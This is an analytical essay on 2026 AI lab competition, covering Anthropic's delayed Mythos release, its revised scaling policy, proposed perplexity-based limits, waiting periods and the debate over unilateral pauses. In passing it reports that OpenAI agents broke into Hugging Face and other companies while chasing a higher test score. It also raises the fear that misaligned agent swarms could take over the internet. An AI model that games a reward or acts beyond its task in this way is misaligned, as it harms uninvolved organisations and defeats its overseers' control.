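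Whatever it had intended, Anthropic went in three years from waiting for other labs' public models to catch up with Claude to leading the field. Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable model available to the public. TIME described the next version, released that June, as Anthropic's latest move in a race that Amodei had worried could end badly. By March 2026 the company was testing Mythos, a model that it called "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" in a draft announcement leaked to Fortune (2026).

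### What holding back Mythos achieved

On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. More than seven weeks later, still only selected users had access, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic then said it expected to offer models of this class to all customers "in the coming weeks", Fortune (2026) reported.

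Safety was only one reason for the delay. In the leaked draft, Anthropic also described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release, so a company with no interest in safety might have waited for part of that time too. But Anthropic wrote there that it wanted to understand the model's risks and help defenders prepare. A purely commercial lab would have had less reason to choose its first users with those goals in mind.

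Delaying a release also slows AI development less than it might seem to. The lab's staff can still use the model to build the next one, and by June Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Every competitor learned from the April announcement what was now possible, even though they could not try the model. The delay gave software companies time to repair their systems, which was a real safety benefit, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic developed AI more slowly.

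OpenAI is a clearer case of a lab interrupting its own development. Altman said the company had to pause model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. That shows a leading lab can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. Still, pausing after an accident is a smaller sacrifice than stopping until someone solves a safety problem that might take years.

### The promise to pause

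Anthropic had once promised something closer to that larger sacrifice. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not pose a risk of catastrophe. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Each higher level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay the release of new models if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for them.

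Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, published in October 2024, the exception was broader, and Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

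Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing Level 3 protections in the first group. It moved several more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop most state-backed thieves, into the second, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations.

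| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
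| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means, for now, that a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. These commitments fit the worked model, in which a safety-motivated lab should use a comfortable lead to work on safety and slow down when its rivals are careful. But the conditions are hard to meet. Labs rarely have clear evidence about one another's unreleased models, and a single careless competitor would void the commitment in the second row. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of showing that their models were safe, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Anthropic has not promised to stop in a close race against a careless rival.

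### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe, because those with the weakest protections would set the pace and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. In remarks to TIME quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

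In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. A company that paused on ambiguous evidence would have had trouble persuading others to follow. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to take some of the strictest precautions. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against theft by the most capable states.

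Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged honesty, because if Anthropic admitted that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. They disliked the new version at first, but they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they decided that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping one the company would not follow. They also say that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation that would solve it.

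This defence is reasonable, but it involves a large concession. In 2023, whether Anthropic would stop depended mainly on how dangerous its own models were. Since February 2026, it has depended mainly on what its rivals are doing. Anthropic could now learn that the danger was much greater and still carry on within its policy, like the safety-motivated lab in the worked model. It would have to explain that decision, because the board and the independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still included the appendix on competitors.

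Anthropic's policy change has not yet measurably sped up AI development. The company met the Level 3 requirements in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. The old policy did cause small delays. Staff once spent almost a week checking whether a new model had reached Level 3, decided that it had not, and released it slightly late. But there is no known case in which Anthropic would have stopped for months under the old rules and kept going under the new ones.

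### Safety policies that rivals copied

The same policy is Anthropic's best example of a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first version. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had often led and caused others to follow. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies with similar frameworks, and say these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

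Some of this would have happened without Anthropic. The company credited the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, and to proposals that governments were already developing. The British government also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. By going first, Anthropic probably got its rivals to act sooner and gave them a model to copy.

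Exceptions to safety commitments may spread between labs, as the commitments themselves did. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its own exception, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

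The frameworks' effect on the speed of AI development depends more on their contents than on their number. The frameworks mostly cover how to test models and protect them from misuse and theft. A company can do all of this and still train its next model as quickly as before. The copied policies may therefore have lowered the risk from each model without delaying advanced AI.

### What would have happened without them

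Release dates are weak evidence that one lab sped up another. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, but training a new model takes months, so OpenAI must have started work on GPT-4o long before it saw Claude 3. A lab can respond to a rival by bringing a launch forward, but only by weeks. All the labs also benefited from better chips and published research, including the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Because of these shared advances, their models would have improved together even if the labs had ignored one another.

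Before Anthropic was founded, the computing power used to train the largest models was already growing about tenfold a year, so Anthropic probably did not cause most of the progress since. But the earlier growth does not show that progress would have continued at the same rate without Anthropic, because someone had to keep paying for larger models.

How much a new lab speeds up AI development depends on where its people and money would otherwise have gone, and on how its rivals respond. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which Anthropic does a fifth of all frontier work for four years and progress is proportional to total work. It shows how many months sooner the industry reaches a given level because Anthropic exists.

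| Share of Anthropic's people and money that would have gone to rivals | Rivals would have worked as hard anyway | Rivals work 10% harder because of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 months | 4 months |
| Three-quarters | 3 months | 7 months |
| None | 12 months | 18 months |

Even if all of Anthropic's employees and funding would otherwise have gone to other labs, Anthropic could still speed up AI development by making its competitors work harder. These figures probably overstate the effect, since doubling the number of researchers does not usually double the rate of progress.

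Among people, Anthropic's founders belong near the top row because they already worked at OpenAI. Some later recruits belong further down because they were willing to build frontier models at Anthropic but not elsewhere. A lab with a reputation for safety can therefore recruit people for capability work who would not have joined a less careful lab.

Anthropic's early donors and investors who cared about safety probably would not have funded a rival, but later investors mostly wanted a good return. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reported that the company was raising billions from Google, Salesforce and Amazon. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. If Anthropic had not existed, much of that money would presumably have gone to other AI companies. Anthropic could not easily have avoided commercial investors. Amodei told Perrigo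 that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that he expected the cost of a frontier model to rise to about $1 billion and then $10 billion.

A forum post called *Anthropic AI made the right call*, written after the release of Claude 3, argues that a strong competitor can discourage investment. If OpenAI alone had the best model, investors could expect it to charge monopoly prices. With several comparable labs, they don't know who will win, and competition will reduce the winner's profits. The argument is sound but incomplete. Investment in AI has grown enormously while several labs have competed for the lead. Investors might have put even more money behind a single leader, but it is at least as likely that each lab's success convinced them there was room for another.

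The case that OpenAI sped up AI development is stronger than the case that Anthropic did. Hao concludes that other companies and investors did not invest heavily in scaling until ChatGPT had shown that scaling could be profitable. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got even $1 billion without a clear account of what the technology would look like and what it would be good for. But by April 2022 Google had trained PaLM, a language model about three times the size of GPT-3, and it was already withholding a chatbot called LaMDA from the public. Google had most of the knowledge it needed but was less willing than OpenAI to take the risk. Without OpenAI, the boom would probably have started later, perhaps by a year or more, though nobody can estimate the delay precisely.

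Anthropic's own effect is harder to see because the company arrived when a race was already likely. Zarkesh, the former employee, believes that Anthropic sped the race up. The evidence fits that view, but it also fits a speedup of only a few months, some of which Anthropic may have offset by waiting to release Claude.

### Labs whose leaders worry less

Meta is a useful comparison because its leaders have played down catastrophic risk from AI. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in 2017 that people who promoted doomsday scenarios about AI were "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. If labs moved fast because they weren't worried about the danger, Meta should have been among the fastest. It opened its AI research lab in 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded, and had far more money.

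Meta was slower to reach the frontier. It released a language model of GPT-3's size in May 2022, two years after OpenAI, and roughly matched GPT-4 only in July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's release. It sped up sharply after falling behind. In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for almost half of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and offered huge pay packages to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. xAI, whose founder says he fears AI, roughly caught up with the leading labs by early 2025, less than two years after its launch. Mistral, a French lab that began the same year and whose chief executive is sceptical of such fears, has never led. But Mistral also had much less money than xAI, which may explain the difference regardless of what either founder believed.

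Meta has sped up AI in another way, by letting anyone download many of its models, so that smaller companies and researchers could build on them without paying for the original training. Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, the numbers needed to run them. Optimists such as Meta may therefore do more to spread existing capabilities, though safety-motivated labs have done more to develop new ones.

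These are too few labs to show that fear makes founders build faster, and there is another explanation for the pattern. LeCun thought large language models would not lead to human-level AI, so Meta had less reason to commit fully to them. Amodei and Sutskever expected them to become extremely powerful. Someone who expects that has reason both to be afraid and to build quickly, whether or not they distrust their rivals. OpenAI might have scaled its models just as fast if its founders had trusted Google to develop AI safely.

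DeepMind's early years help separate the two reasons. Its founders expected AGI and worried about it, but had no serious competitor to distrust. The lab spent much of the 2010s on games and scientific problems such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and Google made large language models a company priority only after ChatGPT came out. This suggests that expecting powerful AI was not enough to make a lab race, and that competition mattered too. But DeepMind's researchers had doubted for years that language models were the quickest way to AGI, and that doubt, rather than the lack of competition, may explain why they worked on other problems.

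## Whether labs slow down when rivals offer to: the pacing proposals of 2026

In the worked model, a lab that builds only because it distrusts its rivals should accept a credible offer to stop, while a lab that is simply optimistic should turn it down. During 2026 the heads of the largest labs repeatedly told one another in public that they would like to go slower. This provides a test of which kind of lab they run, though a weak one, because their offers rarely came with enforceable terms and a lab can welcome a vague offer without doing anything.

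### From Davos to September

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Dario Amodei said he would also like more time, but that rival countries were building the same technology and would be very hard to bind to an agreement. Without that problem, he said, only he and Hassabis would need to agree to slow down, and he was confident they could work it out. If he meant this, distrust of Google DeepMind was not the reason Anthropic kept building.

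On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. After the Hugging Face attack in July, Sam Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI. OpenAI had also helped word that month's staff petition, whose signatories said that competition prevented any single lab from slowing down.

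On 3 September, OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a "generational leap". Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported. The same day, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a step towards AI that builds its own successors.

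The following weekend, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that had nothing to do with their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

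Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, and that all frontier labs should act as if it had happened to them. Former Anthropic staff had described the lab as having a motive to think badly of OpenAI, but Amodei did not take this easy opportunity to argue that OpenAI was worse than Anthropic.

His plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees, so that they could check whether it kept its promises. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its rivals did, but the steps that would slow it down depended on other labs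 and governments.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that kept the labs in the same order would suit whoever was in front, so rivals had reason to be suspicious of the proposal, and approval from Altman and Musk, who were behind, is a little more informative. But approving it required nothing of them, so they may have wanted a slowdown or merely wanted to be seen supporting one.

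### A limit based on predicting text

The labs could not agree to stop at a certain level of capability without a way to measure it. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits and suggested perplexity as the shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of a text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well it does this. If the model gives the correct fragment a probability *p*, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, and

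perplexity = e^(average loss).

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing between two equally likely fragments. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards it has used internal code that it keeps out of training, so that models can't score well by memorising the answers. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. When the loss reached about 0.76, models began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability that models gave the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%.

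Those are small changes for such a large difference in ability, so a limit would have to be precise. An error of 0.05 would be more than a fifth of the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and a model that can do new mathematics. Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would not cross an initial limit until they could monitor their AI's behaviour to a specified standard.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. His first objection was that each lab tests its models on its own code, so the scores are not comparable. Repetitive code is easier to predict than unusual code. Labs can also divide text into fragments of different sizes. If two models have the same total loss of 760 on a file, but one lab cuts the file into 1,000 fragments and the other into 800, their average losses per fragment are 0.76 and 0.95. Only the first model would then appear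 to have reached the level at which OpenAI's models began solving open problems, even though both predict the file equally well.

Outsiders could fix much of this by giving every lab the same secret test and measuring the loss per character. That would not answer Kaplan's other objection, that reinforcement learning after pretraining, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, can make the model far more capable without improving its perplexity. A limit on perplexity alone would treat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 as equals because they have almost the same loss, near 0.904, even though they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

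Kaplan warned that if labs had to limit pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous. The concern is reasonable, because rewarding high scores can teach a model to cheat, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to raise their score on a test. Limits could still work, but they need to cover the finished system as well as pretraining. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan proposed outside evaluators, whom OpenAI's essays had left out.

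### Two essays on 30 November

Altman and Greg Brockman took up Pachocki's idea in a joint essay on 30 November. They wanted labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to require proof of adequate safeguards before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

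Their argument differed from the one Altman made to Musk in 2015, when the main question was whether Google would build advanced AI first. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was far beyond their understanding. If so, it would be dangerous for even a careful lab to build one, and a company could not justify doing so by pointing to a worse rival.

On the same day, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again favoured slowing down but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Distrust of rival labs would explain "infeasible", but "undesirable" suggests that he would decline a general stop even if he could have one.

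Amodei gave three reasons for building AI: authoritarian states must not build it first, it will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. If those states stopped too, the first reason would disappear, but the other two, which rest on optimism about AI, would remain. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. In a television interview in September, quoted by So8res, he had said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

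Despite these remarks, Amodei thinks the current pace of the race is too fast. He seems optimistic about what careful people could do with more time, but pessimistic about what happens without it. A founder with those views should welcome a slower race and refuse a permanent stop, which is what he did. The worked model's safety-motivated lab, which builds only because of its rivals, is therefore too simple a description of Anthropic.

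Amodei also conceded that leading "accelerates the field", and that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. Both admissions weaken Anthropic's case for staying in front. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top, and that its rivals copy it in both. If Anthropic could influence them nearly as well from a close second place, staying in front would gain it only a little more influence while making the race much faster.

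The essay outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and wider powers to pace frontier AI development. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, had not gone that far. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that the pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. Six weeks later, Amodei recommended them to Congress and said that states should be free to go further in most areas.

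### What the labs gave up

Anthropic took three steps without waiting for its rivals. It brought in the embedded evaluators, who have started work. It delayed a pretraining run by six weeks while continuing its other research. As an experiment, it also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

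The evaluators don't slow anything down themselves, and race models differ on whether it helps for labs to know more about one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, seeing a rival's progress sooner makes a slower pace easier to sustain, but Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities made a race more dangerous. Outsiders with this access may also report things the company would have preferred to keep private.

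Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because staff and AI agents can keep looking for better methods during the delay and use them when the run begins.

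The 14-day wait should matter more, because it applies to the work that speeds up AI development. Amodei wants every lab to wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Lifland assumes that labs keep the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over its own development.

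| Wait before a new model helps with capability research | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, adopted by Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

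The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. They explain that the delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, used a simpler calculation and got a longer delay of 84 days, by assuming six more generations of models, each held back for 14 days. That calculation assumes no progress during each wait, and Häggström still considered the offer hopelessly inadequate.

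Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that Anthropic's own wait adds about a tenth of a year, and that a rule making every lab wait 60 days would add about a third. If the same pattern held for longer waits, labs would have to hold each model back for roughly six months to gain a full year.

OpenAI may have made a larger sacrifice. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". This slows a lab more directly than putting off one run. But the description is OpenAI's own, and its proposal for future limits named no outside verifier who could confirm a similar pause.

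According to Axios, the New York legislator Alex Bores noted that OpenAI had tried to water down or block plans in Massachusetts and other states to make outside audits compulsory. Anthropic told investors that its potential market was worth more than $30 trillion, and it continued to use AI to build better AI. Google had signed the September accord, which sets no limit on speed.

By late November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought that their most capable internal models were safe to release, according to an Axios report described by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. They were debating whether to keep future models internal, or whether to train them at all. As with Mythos, staff could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a lab could look restrained to its customers while moving as fast as before.

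### Why they slowed so little

The labs' leaders asked for much more slowing than they delivered. Distrust of rivals is one explanation with some support. Even the labs that most clearly signalled a wish to slow down made the more demanding parts of their plans conditional on other labs doing the same. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for all labs but adopted only 14 days unilaterally. A lab would do this if it feared losing its place to a less careful rival, but also if it feared losing customers.

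#### Commercial pressure

According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. A lab that stopped for months could lose customers and investors even if its rivals were perfectly careful. Commercial pressure also explains why the labs preferred steps that let them keep selling their products. It explains less well OpenAI's September pause, if that was as costly as Altman and Brockman said, or Anthropic's decision to let evaluators in shortly before going public.

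Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. This is true for both safety-motivated and commercial labs, so a lab's support for a rule that binds everybody isn't evidence of which kind it is. Its behaviour before such a rule exists is better evidence, and it suggests that both labs were willing to accept delays of weeks but have so far been unwilling to give up their place at the frontier.

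#### China

American officials cited China as the reason not to pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Amodei makes the same argument against a full stop in his essays.

Fear of China can't easily explain why American labs wouldn't slow down together. If the United States is several months ahead, its labs could all wait 60 days and stay ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the country has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. But open-weight Chinese models are closing the gap, so the time available for a slowdown is shrinking.

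People who raise this objection also tend to treat a joint pause as if only one side would observe it. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks this with a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing that both countries stop training new models, and an opponent keeps asking what will happen when China doesn't. The supporter grants that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat. Those are doubts about whether a deal would hold, and verification could partly address them. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that restraint by both countries is the rational choice for each. If so, the labs have been treating the race between the two countries as fixed when their governments could change it.

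#### Antitrust law

Competition law limits what rival companies may agree on. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. The subscribers alleged that public support for slowing down by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety, but Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

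The suit gives labs a real reason to be careful about joint limits and even conditional offers, since "we will slow down if you do" can sound like the start of a negotiation between competitors. But a company that delays its own models longer hasn't made an agreement with anyone, so antitrust law doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself instead of 60, though it may explain why the labs reached no private deal on speed.

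#### Disagreement over what to measure

The argument about perplexity is a real technical dispute, and Kaplan's figures support Anthropic's side. The dispute could delay a shared ceiling on capability, but labs can still slow down in several useful ways that don't require measuring capability on a common scale. A waiting period only requires counting days, and an evaluator can confirm that a company has stopped a training run without knowing how capable the resulting model would have been.

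Zarkesh, the former Anthropic employee, had warned that a lab that distrusts its rivals will always find reasonable objections to their proposals. Kaplan's reply raised reasonable objections, but it also included Anthropic's own figures and an alternative, which a lab looking only for an excuse would have had little reason to publish. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of good faith if it named a measure it would accept and the level at which it would stop.

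None of these explanations accounts for everything, but distrust and commercial pressure together fit best, because both make a lab reluctant to move alone and willing to accept a rule that binds its competitors. China helps explain the refusal of a long pause, and the law makes private deals harder. Of the possible motives, the evidence from 2026 comes closest to ruling out the simplest kind of optimism, because a founder who held it would have seen no point in slowing down.

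### What a safer lab should do

The pacing essays left open what a lab should do if it really is more careful than its rivals and they won't stop. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) defends staying in the race. SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") is the view that worried labs should stop, and worried employees should quit, whatever anyone else does.

Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. In Plan C, his fallback, the labs that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can. Just before AI becomes superintelligent, they pause together and use their joint lead for safety research, then release the safest AI they can manage at the last moment before a careless rival overtakes them. They pause this late because they can then study, and get help from, AI that is almost superintelligent. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but sees nothing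 better if a global pause fails. He objects that SURA would give up Plan C for little or no gain.

In the worked model, too, a safety-motivated lab should spend a growing lead on safety. But Plan C puts off most of that spending until the end. Until then, a lab following the plan builds as fast as a lab that only wants to win, so outsiders can't tell the two apart by their conduct. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes roughly this complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that Plan C amounts to a cruder wish to dominate: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He prefers rules that would work well if everyone followed them, but if every lab that believes itself careful followed Plan C, they would all race.

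Alexander replied that labs should try hard for a pause with their rivals, but that failing to get one doesn't oblige the better side to surrender, just as nobody would ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert because war is evil. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) instead imagines drug cartels planning to overthrow Mexico's government. A group of citizens builds its own militia to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the state, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the citizens' militia or arrest its members too.

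The analogies differ in whether the better side's own project is dangerous. The careful lab in the worked example still carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, whereas Ukraine's army is not at risk of killing everyone by accident. Alexander's comparison with nuclear disarmament is closer, because nuclear weapons endanger everyone, whoever owns them. But one country's nuclear weapons can deter another from using its own, while a second superintelligence would not deter the first from going wrong.

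#### Whether there will be a lead to spend

Plan C requires a long enough lead over rivals. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is following something like this plan, but expects it to have a lead of less than a month for safety work. CA23 grants that Anthropic's models are better aligned than OpenAI's in everyday use and that the company has probably improved some of its rivals' practices, but neither helps much if Anthropic has only a few weeks to make a superintelligent AI safe.

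A short lead can also create the same problem as a close race. In the worked example, a month of safety work slightly raised the total risk when the labs were level, because the less careful rival won more often. A lab with a three-week lead could therefore reach the point where it had planned to use that lead for safety work and conclude that doing so would be too risky.

The length of a lab's lead depends partly on which rivals it considers careful. Suppose Anthropic is three weeks ahead of OpenAI and five months ahead of any lab that wouldn't join a pause. If Anthropic trusts OpenAI to pause too, they have five months for safety research. If it doesn't, it has three weeks. Distrust of rivals is supposed to justify building a lead and using it for safety research, but if that distrust is mistaken, it could ruin the plan by taking away more than four months. Trusting OpenAI is also risky,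 because it could use a pause to overtake Anthropic.

#### Stopping first, and starting again

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked too weak a version of the unilateral pause. A lab could announce that it had stopped capability research, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move people to alignment and products instead of laying them off. If nobody followed, it would resume training, having lost some time but not its place in the industry.

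The worked example shows when this is worth trying. Suppose a lab pauses for a month in a close race. If nobody follows, the total risk rises by about 0.3 percentage points, as before. If others do follow, suppose the extra time for safety research lowers the risk by three points. The lab should then try if it sees more than about a 10% chance that others will follow. If it thinks its rival would bring a 50% risk instead of 30%, a failed pause raises the total risk by 1.3 points, and the chance has to be above about 31%. A lab that distrusts its rival this much will also think the rival less likely to follow, which gives it another reason not to try.

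Irving disputes that promising to pause only once others have agreed is easier for a lab than pausing first, because the lab would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals' promises were good enough, and companies rarely act on such evidence. If a lab stops first, its rivals can see that it has stopped. But the lab must also judge when to resume, and if it loses patience after a month, it may give up just as a rival is about to join.

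Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well not happen and that many of the good outcomes would then come from fallback plans. But he doubts that calls to stop damage those plans, and expects reasonable calls to help on the whole. People who leave labs and explain why can make a pause more likely, while those who stay can still prepare in case it fails. On this view, the two camps disagree more about how loudly outsiders should ask labs to stop than about what labs should do.

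#### A pause before a treaty

The AI Futures Project wants AI research and development to pause before any deal exists. Lifland proposes stopping as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so neither Plan C nor a purely domestic slowdown would provide enough time.

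If the pause bound all the American labs, it would remove the reason they give for racing one another. Anthropic would not have to trust OpenAI, and a lab that builds only because of its domestic rivals should accept it. Amodei's refusal to endorse a pause is therefore more informative than his doubts about perplexity, though he could answer that the rival he has in mind is China.

The proposal also shifts the problem of distrust from labs to countries. American officials would have to judge whether China was stalling, cheating or only slow to respond, and how long they could safely wait. They would probably know less about Chinese labs than Anthropic knows about OpenAI, where many of Anthropic's people have worked. If they assumed the worst too soon, the pause would end before China had much chance to respond.
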